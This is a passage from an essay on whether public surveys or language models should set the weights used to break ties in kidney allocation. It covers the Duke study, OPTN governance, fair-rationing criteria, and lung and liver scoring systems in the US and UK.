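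Many programs instead use a weighted sum, which gives every patient a fixed number of points for each additional year or dependent. This can misrepresent what people think. One interviewee thought that a parent's death caused enormous suffering whether it left one child or two, and so saw dependents "as more binary than necessarily thinking about number". Suppose, with invented weights, that having any dependents counts for as much as eight extra years of life. Zero, one and two dependents are then worth 0, 8 and 8. A weighted sum has to rise by the same amount for each dependent, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 4 each time instead of by 8 and then 0.

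| Patient | Interviewee's value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| No dependents, 16 years to gain | 16 | 16 |
| One dependent, 10 years to gain | 18 | 14 |
| One dependent, 13 years to gain | 21 | 17 |
| Two dependents, 10 years to gain | 18 | 18 |

Between the first two patients, the interviewee would choose the one with a dependent, but the weighted sum ranks the one without higher. Between the last two, the interviewee would choose the patient with more years to gain, but the weighted sum ranks the one with a second dependent higher. More answers from the same person wouldn't correct these mistakes, because they come from the formula. A researcher who knew about the interviewee's view could record dependents as yes or no, but that would misrepresent people who do care about the number.

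This criticism applies less to the published Duke scores than to a working exchange that might follow them. The Duke study used only two values for each attribute, so there were no thresholds to miss, and it scored each profile separately, so the scores could reflect interactions between attributes. A working exchange couldn't ask the public about every combination of attributes, so it would need a formula to score the rest.

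Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion as they talked. Two of them changed their minds, when they tried to give reasons, about whether dependents should count. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said they might choose differently if they knew more about the patients. A survey would have recorded all their answers as equally firm.

Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One hoped that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare the person in charge some guilt. Another objected that AI systems "don't think like me" and might rank priorities differently. Keswani and colleagues share this second worry and argue that a program should not only reach the same answers as people but also process the relevant facts in much the same way. The answer may matter more than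 the process to a patient who loses a tie, but a program that copies familiar choices for the wrong reasons is likely to go wrong in unfamiliar cases.

### Could language models replace the participants?

Because surveys are slow and people are inconsistent, researchers might ask a language model instead. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares nine models' answers with people's answers to kidney choices from the earlier studies. Dickerson, who worked on the original project, wrote it with Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce of Penn State. They presented it in June 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The human answers came from research participants with no specified medical training, so the comparison doesn't show how the models differ from doctors.

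The team first asked each model about 14 of McElfresh's pairs 60 times. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The models mostly agreed with people when patients differed only in age or drinking, but less reliably when patients differed in number of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer dependents.

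The team then gave the models all 28 pairs from the Duke survey. Every model's top two and bottom two profiles matched those of the human participants. Among the profiles in between, several models based their choices on one attribute. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' ages and illnesses, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they were given their earlier answers, but the order reversed without them.

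When the team offered a coin toss, the models hardly ever chose it. Offering other ways to avoid choosing between the patients, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

When a model gives the same answer 60 times, the result is more like one person repeating an answer than a survey of 60 people. Treating it as a survey would greatly exaggerate public agreement. If people split 83 to 17 over a pair of patients, the Bradley-Terry model would make one patient's score about five times the other's. With the average split from the model with the most uniform answers, the ratio would be more than 400. Such consistency isn't necessarily a fault in an adviser. Boerstler's participants were also very consistent in easy cases, which is no reason to think them worse judges.

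Training on human answers helped somewhat. The researchers took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% of choices predicted correctly to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program, predicted 78% correctly. When tossing a coin was also an option, Qwen rose from 45% to 66%. But more than 60% of the trained models' coin tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin toss. A model trained this way still needs a human survey, and it seems to add little to what a simple statistical method can learn from the same answers.

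### Better ways of asking

Some of these problems are easy to fix. A survey could offer a coin toss as an option and repeat a few of its pairs a week later. If most people chose the coin, or kept changing their minds, the program could treat the two patients as equal and draw lots. The main practical difficulty is keeping participants. Only 29 of the 82 people who joined Boerstler's second study answered all 600 questions, and those who stay may not be typical. Two short sessions would lose fewer people and could still identify the least stable answers. Researchers can't avoid hard pairs, however, because those show how a person trades one attribute against another.

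Keswani and colleagues also want a separate model for each person, perhaps combining rules with weights. This would help most in a program that advises one surgeon. It would capture the view of the interviewee who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, without imposing that view on everyone else. But flexible models need many answers from each person. The neural network in McElfresh's second survey almost perfectly reproduced the 20 answers it had learned from, but it assigned lower probabilities to the typical person's next 20 answers than an even three-way guess would have. A national exchange must also apply one rule to all its patients, so even perfect models of each person would not settle how to combine them.

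The most ambitious reply is to have people deliberate before they vote. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Their interviews give this idea some support, since people noticed new considerations when they had to explain themselves. Some apparent instability in survey answers may come from people who are still working out what they think. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan to correct for ignorance and confusion has a similar aim, but a computer would have to predict the revisions that people in an assembly can make themselves.

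But people don't always judge better after changing their minds. If a sentence attributed to fictitious psychologists can move people's choices by 20 points, a confident expert or a skilled facilitator could sway an assembly as much. To check for this, organisers could run several assemblies with different experts and ask the members again a few months later. Views that stayed the same across assemblies and over time would be much better evidence of what people think on reflection than answers to a single online survey. Those views might still conflict. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings and help people who were unsure, but two people who understand each other perfectly may still disagree about whether a father of three should come before a younger man with no children.

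## Who has the right to set the weights?

Someone has to settle disagreements like that one before a matching program can run. For kidneys from deceased donors, American law assigns the job to the OPTN. Congress provided for the network in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 and asked it to distribute organs equitably. HHS (1999) set out the details in the Final Rule, whose stated purpose is the most equitable and medically effective use of organs "donated in trust for transplantation".

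### How American allocation rules get their authority

Under the Final Rule (eCFR, *Allocation of organs*, as of June 2026), the OPTN's board of directors makes organ allocation policies. These policies must rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, and avoid waste and futile transplants. Priority rankings must use objective and measurable medical criteria as far as possible and put the most urgent patients first. The OPTN may consider that some patients have a treatment, such as dialysis, that keeps them alive while they wait.

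The board must also invite public comment on its proposals and take the comments into account, but it doesn't count them as votes. It then sends the policy to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, with computer simulations of the likely effects if the Secretary asks for them. Anyone who still disagrees can write to the Secretary.

Weights taken from surveys would have trouble meeting the medical standard for the waiting list. A patient's past drinking can be medical information, but the public's preference for another patient isn't a medical criterion. The Final Rule lets the OPTN test experimental policies for a limited time if it has a research design and a data collection plan, and objectors can appeal to the Secretary. A supporter of the Duke method could ask for such a trial, though the OPTN would presumably still have to show that the weights rested on sound medical judgment.

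The OPTN is being restructured. *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026) recounts that UNOS ran the OPTN for more than 35 years under a single national contract, until Congress called for more independence and competition. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the OPTN now has an elected board separate from its contractors, and that several companies share the work. UNOS still runs the national matching system but no longer supports the committees that draft policy.

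The change has slowed policymaking. After two public meetings in spring 2026, HRSA said that the OPTN was activating committees only as needed and would resume broader policy work once a new contractor was in place to support them. HRSA planned to choose that contractor in the summer. By August, all the committees were using a shared online platform, and HRSA (2026) was inviting comments on the application forms for board and committee members.

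Patients' representation in the system has also been in doubt. Eight board members who represented patients and donors resigned in 2025, and the American Society of Transplantation (AST) feared that the reforms were leaving these groups out. The board has had a new vice president for patient and donor affairs since July 2026, according to HRSA. The official process has a legal basis that online surveys lack, but it doesn't always include the views of the people it affects.

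### Which rules bind a kidney exchange?

The Final Rule's section on allocation covers only "cadaveric organs", meaning organs from the dead. Kidneys in an exchange come from living donors, so the section's requirements about medical criteria and urgency don't directly apply to them. The OPTN still treats the priority points in its own exchange as national policy, and it sought public comment on the 2015 changes.

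Private exchanges set their own priorities. The hospitals that use them belong to the OPTN, and federal law requires transplant hospitals to follow OPTN rules, as PolicyRisk's *HRSA Tweaks Transplant Network Membership Paperwork Again* (2025) notes in its summary of a government notice. Those rules protect living donors in several ways, but they don't specify which of two equally large sets of swaps a private exchange should choose. Its managers could adopt something like the Duke scores without seeking public comment or federal approval, though discrimination law might still stop them. The scores could therefore be easiest to adopt in private exchanges, where patients have the fewest ways to object.

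European law leans more clearly towards medical criteria. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* (Lebret, 2023) discusses a protocol to the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and medicine. The protocol requires "transparent, objective and duly justified rules according to medical criteria". Governments otherwise have wide discretion over scarce treatments, and the European Court of Human Rights examines distinctions by age less strictly than distinctions by sex or race. But a neutral rule that harms a protected group in practice can be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it. If a penalty for past drinking fell mainly on one ethnic group, a government would have to justify it, and majority support in a survey would be a weak justification.

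### What standing do survey participants have?

The legitimacy objection is that the people who answered the Duke survey had no right to decide who gets a kidney. They weren't experts, they didn't represent the country, they were accountable to nobody, and they gave no reasons that a rejected patient could dispute. This objection comes mostly from allocation law and general work on fair rationing, so applying it to the Duke study is an inference.

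The participants clearly lacked expertise. They had to weigh skin cancer in remission without being told the prognosis, and Freedman and colleagues agree that anyone making such judgments in earnest should be able to get expert advice. Participants also answered quickly, finishing the survey in seven minutes on average, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 28 choices. The fastest took a minute and a half, or about three seconds per choice.

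Who is surveyed matters because groups differ in what they want. Elalouf reviews an American study in which African Americans were more likely than white people to think that everyone who needs a transplant should have high priority. Another study found that preferences differed notably by ethnic origin, including how willing people were to favour patients with less severe illness. People with kidney failure, who know what dialysis is like and would have to live under the rule, took part in the Duke survey only by chance.

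The survey respondents' lack of accountability is less of a problem than it first seems. Voters and jurors don't have to answer for their decisions either, and few people think that makes elections illegitimate. The officials who act on the survey results should be accountable. The danger is that an exchange could avoid accountability by telling a patient that the public chose the weights. That would be false, because a few hundred people, each paid about a dollar, only imagined making a choice, and none of them voted to bind anyone.

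The lack of reasons is the most serious part of the objection. Suppose a 70-year-old loses a tie-break and asks why. If the program used a survival estimate, she could argue that her diabetes was recorded wrongly, or that the estimate was too inaccurate to decide between two patients. If it used the survey weight for age, she could dispute only whether she was really 70.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that people deserve to know the reasons when an AI decides against them. They make this point against deep-learning systems, which are hard to interpret, and argue that a model built from recognisable attributes does better. From such a model, a patient can learn, for example, that her age counted against her. This is an improvement but not a full reason, because she would also want to know whether her age mattered because she had fewer years to gain or because she had already had a long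 life. The Duke scores don't show which.

### Four conditions for fair rationing

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a well-known test for decisions like these. They were thinking about American health insurers' decisions about which treatments to pay for. They held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about the right principles for rationing, so its legitimacy has to come from a fair process. Their standard, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions, now usually known as publicity, relevance, appeals and enforcement.

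Publicity means that an organisation must publish both its decisions and its reasons for them. The Duke team (Freedman and colleagues) did well on the decisions. They published the scores and made the matching code available, so anyone could work out which of two tied patients would get priority. They could say much less about the reasons, because the survey that produced the weights recorded what respondents chose but not why.

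Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet patients' needs with limited resources. A patient who loses should be able to see the reason as fair, even if she would have weighed it differently. The Duke researchers used a headcount instead, and even a criminal record qualified by that test. Age could meet the relevance condition if the reason for considering it was the number of years a patient would gain. The fact that most people chose someone else could not meet it, because the patient would learn nothing from it about her own claim.

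A defender of surveys could answer that fair-minded people often accept several reasons and disagree only about their weights, and that voting is a fair way to settle that disagreement. That seems right, and it is a sensible use for a survey. But the vote can't also decide which reasons are acceptable, so someone has to do that beforehand.

The appeals condition requires that people be able to challenge decisions and that the organisation revise its rules when it learns something new. The Duke method has no such procedure, although researchers could repeat the survey every few years. Individual appeals would be harder to add. In the American liver system, doctors can ask a national review board for more priority if a patient's score understates how ill she is. A survey score doesn't measure the patient's condition, so patients couldn't appeal on those grounds. An exchange could at least record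 each tie and tell patients when they lost one because of the weights.

Enforcement means that someone makes sure the organisation meets the other three conditions. HRSA could do this for the national exchange. In a private exchange, enforcement would depend on the managers, or on hospitals willing to leave if the managers refused.

The Duke method, as published, does not fully meet any of the four conditions, but it was never meant to be a complete procedure. The OPTN's priority points don't easily meet them either. It is hard to think of a reason why a past donor's bonus should be exactly one and a half times a child's. Daniels and Sabin's test is also incomplete. A board could follow every step and still adopt an unjust rule, and people who disagree about the rule may also disagree about who counts as fair-minded.

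### The researchers' defence

The Duke researchers accept much of this. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and don't want an exchange to use its weights. They concede that their online participants may not represent the population. Dickerson told The Outline that he didn't think anyone on the team wanted "fully crowdsourcing the organ allocation process". He thought they had described a more principled way to combine people's preferences.

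For a working exchange, Freedman and colleagues would have medical experts help choose the attributes, and patients, donors, surgeons, other hospital staff and policymakers help set the weights. The researchers leave the design of this process to future work. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but most of the legitimacy would have to come from the process. If 20 surgeons and 2,000 members of the public answer the same survey, the surgeons have almost no influence when every answer counts equally, but each surgeon has 100 times as much influence as each member of the public when the two groups count equally. The Bradley-Terry model works with either arrangement and can't be used to determine which one is fair.

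Freedman and colleagues also doubt that doctors should have the most say in setting the weights. They remark in a footnote that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children. A kidney specialist knows better than most people how long a transplant is likely to last, but not how to compare five extra years of life with a child's need for a parent. Transplant doctors might still know something useful, such as how often families cope when a parent stays on dialysis.

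Freedman and colleagues' comparison with existing committees is also somewhat persuasive. Committees already set weights, and they point out that the American exchange has considered which hospital registered a pair, as well as medical factors. But the comparison has to include how the committee reaches its weights, because the OPTN publishes its proposals and answers comments on them. It would be fairer to put the Duke method and the committee through the same process and compare how well supported the resulting weights are.

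Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg criticize hospital ethics committees. Members rarely have time to study all the information, and meetings can be too short for everyone to speak. Some members listen more readily to certain colleagues than to others with equally good arguments, and members may talk each other into agreeing. Surveying people individually avoids this social pressure, but without discussion, nobody can point out what a participant has overlooked.

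Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give several reasons for consulting the public. Experts often have different values from the community they serve and can sometimes learn from it. The public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented. Ignoring those values can also cause misunderstandings and make people less willing to support the hospital. The two also plan to survey doctors and hospital administrators, and suggest that a doctor might like to know how many colleagues or members of the public would judge a case differently.

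The argument from payment supports only a limited right to be heard. Taxpayers also fund the courts, but that doesn't mean a poll should decide a trial. Paying for a service gives people a say in its general rules and budget, but doesn't obviously entitle them to rank the individuals who use it, who are taxpayers too. An argument from donation may be stronger, since organs are gifts from the public. In an organ exchange, though, the gift comes from the patient's own friend or relative, who presumably wants that patient to have a good chance of a transplant.

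The researchers say that AI should help people decide, not decide for them. Schaich Borg told The Outline that it could expose people's biases so that people could discuss them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that they don't want to replace doctors or hand the decision over completely to AI in the foreseeable future. Some critics fear that people who rely on a moral AI will lose the skill of judging for themselves, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this danger is overblown.

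This is a good defence of a program that advises a surgeon, but not of the team's kidney-exchange program, which searches through more combinations than any person could examine and returns a set of swaps. A doctor can turn down a donor for her own patient, but she doesn't see the ties or choose between the patients in them. She has little more choice with the waiting list. ABC News explains that a transplant team decides only whether to accept an organ for the patient to whom the system has offered it. In both systems, people make moral judgments mainly when they write the rules.

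Freedman and colleagues argue that AI researchers should be closely involved in determining the weights. Researchers can explain what the weights will do, and they share responsibility for the consequences. But they also have influence they may not notice. The Duke team decided to represent bad habits by five drinks a day, to compare patients of 30 and 70, and to leave dependents out of the second survey. Each choice affected the scores at least as much as any participant's answers did, so researchers who write the questions need as much oversight as the participants.

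### The plan to rank patients by life-years

The American waiting list offers a test of both sides, because experts once designed a formula for it and the public objected. In the 2000s, the OPTN's kidney committee worked on a plan known as "life years from transplant". The formula estimated how long each patient would live with a transplant and without one, and counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney. Suppose that a younger patient would live 20 years with a transplant or ten on dialysis, and an older one ten years or six:

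Younger patient: 20 − (0.8 × 10) = 12

Older patient: 10 − (0.8 × 6) = 5.2

The plan also gave credit for time already spent on dialysis, but many older patients would still have moved down the list. When the committee presented the idea at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a patient with an inherited kidney disease, argued that it would be unfair to people like him. Others doubted that the formula was accurate enough, or complained that they couldn't understand it. The plan also raised problems under age-discrimination law. The committee eventually dropped it and adopted a much narrower use of predicted survival in the 2014 rules. David Robinson tells the story in *Voices in the Code* (2022).

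Robinson draws a hopeful conclusion. *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* excerpts an article adapted from the book, subheaded "A more democratic approach to A.I. is messy, but it can work." He admires kidney doctors for accepting, since the days of the Seattle committee, that technical expertise gives them no special moral standing.

This supports the Duke team's view that experts shouldn't choose the values alone, but it gives much less support to the team's method. A survey like Duke's, whose respondents strongly preferred younger patients, would probably have encouraged the committee to keep the plan. The people who spoke at the meetings had a personal stake and were no more representative than an online sample. But they made arguments that the committee had to answer, and some of those arguments were good regardless of who made them.

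The process was also slow, taking eleven years from the start of the review to the new rules. The committee expected those rules to add thousands of years of life annually, so by its estimate each year of delay lost that many. Public objections caused only part of the delay, but a survey that takes weeks is clearly attractive by comparison.

### Asking people about weights for the waiting list

The OPTN has since tried something closer to the Duke method. Under a system called continuous distribution, each patient gets a single score that adds up weighted points for goals such as medical urgency and expected survival. To inform the weights for kidneys, the OPTN ran an online exercise in 2022 that was open to patients, donor families, transplant professionals and the general public. Participants compared the goals two at a time.

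The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, which Elalouf says has been used extensively to develop organ allocation systems. Participants say how much more important one factor is than another, not just which they prefer. If someone thinks urgency is twice as important as waiting time, and waiting time is three times as important as distance, the weights should be in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. If they then say urgency is only twice as important as distance, their answers conflict, and the method measures the size of the inconsistency.

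With this method, a slight preference that everyone shares produces only a small difference in the weights, which avoids one of the Duke method's flaws. But people have to give precise ratios, which they may find hard. The exercise was also open to anyone, so participants selected themselves, and the results can't be assumed to represent the public any better than Duke's survey did.

The important difference is that the OPTN's committee treated the answers as one source of advice, alongside simulations and its members' own judgment, instead of putting them straight into a formula. Bunnik mentions a similar proposal from an American research group, which would use machine learning to show ethicists and community groups the likely results of different combinations of principles. People could revise their weights after seeing who would gain or lose, which the Duke participants had no chance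 to do.

Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, in March 2023. A quarter of the possible points depend on the risk of dying without a transplant and another quarter on expected survival after one. Being under 18 is worth 20 points out of 100, and having been a living donor is worth five. Despite careful preparation, patients with blood type O received fewer transplants than expected under the first version, and the OPTN changed the points for blood type within months. Its board made further emergency changes to the lung score in 2026, which HRSA reports are now in effect.

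The kidney version has stalled. HRSA reviewed cases in which organs had gone to patients out of order on the list, and found that the system needed more consistent safeguards. It told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with the problem. In January 2026, officials and the board were reviewing draft proposals, including a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. The pause was unrelated to the public's answers, but the weights matter only if organs go to the patients who rank highest.

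### A British liver score that disadvantaged the young

Liver allocation in Britain shows what can go wrong when experts design a score. Until 2018, transplant centres largely chose which of their own patients would get a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, then introduced a national score for most adults with chronic liver disease. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how much longer the patient would live with the transplant than without it. NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to the patient who would gain the most time.

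The score counts survival only over the next five years. This looks like a technical decision, since doctors can predict five years better than 20, but it has large effects. In this invented example, both patients need the same liver:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next 5, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Years lived out of the next 5, without one | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Benefit over 5 years | 1.2 | 2.0 |
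| Years lived out of the next 25, with a transplant | 20 | 12 |
| Years lived out of the next 25, without one | 6 | 3 |
| Benefit over 25 years | 14 | 9 |

The 60-year-old ranks higher if survival is counted over five years, but the 30-year-old ranks higher if it is counted over 25. Nearly everyone who gets a transplant lives for most of the first five years, so the score adds little for young patients' longer future. It also marks them down for being more likely to survive for a while without a transplant. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia, Webb and colleagues found that the score put younger adults at a disadvantage.

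A few lay people looking at sample cases might have noticed this before the score came into use. If most of them had chosen the 30-year-old in the table, the designers would have had to explain why their formula didn't rank that patient first. Surveys like Duke's may be more useful for this kind of check than for producing weights. The check doesn't assume the public is right, because the designers might have a good answer, which patients could then judge for themselves.

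### Do experts and the public disagree?

The argument over who should set the weights would matter less if experts and lay people wanted the same things, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the Australian survey in Bunnik's review, the public leaned towards need and professionals towards results. But in a British study, the public cared more about saving the most lives than about treating the sickest first, and German patients and their representatives also gave priority to people likely to live longer and better after a transplant. Bunnik concludes that there is no single public preference, and little evidence that the public and professionals weigh fairness and benefit differently. This weakens Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's claim that experts often have different values from the community.

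Professionals are no better than the public at ignoring social worth. In a survey by Neuberger and colleagues that Elalouf reviews, family doctors and hospital clinicians both put a patient's likely work status after a transplant among their top three criteria, while the public did not. All three groups thought antisocial behaviour and substance abuse should count against a patient.

Elalouf's own interviews suggest the opposite. Most of the 25 Israeli experts rated waiting time and prognosis as the most important factors, and care for other people's well-being was among the least important. The sample was small, though, and its "experts" included professors of ethics and law and the chairman of a kidney patients' association.

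Some specialists don't want to set the weights. Elalouf describes interviews with kidney doctors at 15 Australian centres, who saw their main duty as getting their own patients access to a transplant. They had personal views about how to balance fairness and benefit to society, but thought policymakers and the public should decide. Some were also frustrated that they felt obliged to protect their centre's reputation by selecting "good" patients, a conflict of interest that gives them a good reason to want someone else to write the rules.

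Bunnik doesn't think the public's wishes should settle the matter either, and finds their proper role in policy unclear. Her main example is patients who caused their own illness. Studies consistently find that lay people want these patients to have less chance of an organ, but she sees no valid ethical case for this, since addiction is a treatable illness that depends largely on factors outside a patient's control. She argues that the public shouldn't always prevail when it disagrees with experts. She adds that transplant professionals need not share the public's punitive attitude, but the clinicians in Neuberger's survey did.

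Her argument that what people want doesn't determine what is right applies to doctors too. A rule that penalised drinkers would need the same justification whether it came from a committee of surgeons or an online survey. Bunnik advises policymakers to state openly how much weight they give to each principle and to monitor what happens to different groups of patients. The Duke method makes it easy to state the weights, but the people who adopt them would still have to defend them to the patients who lose out.
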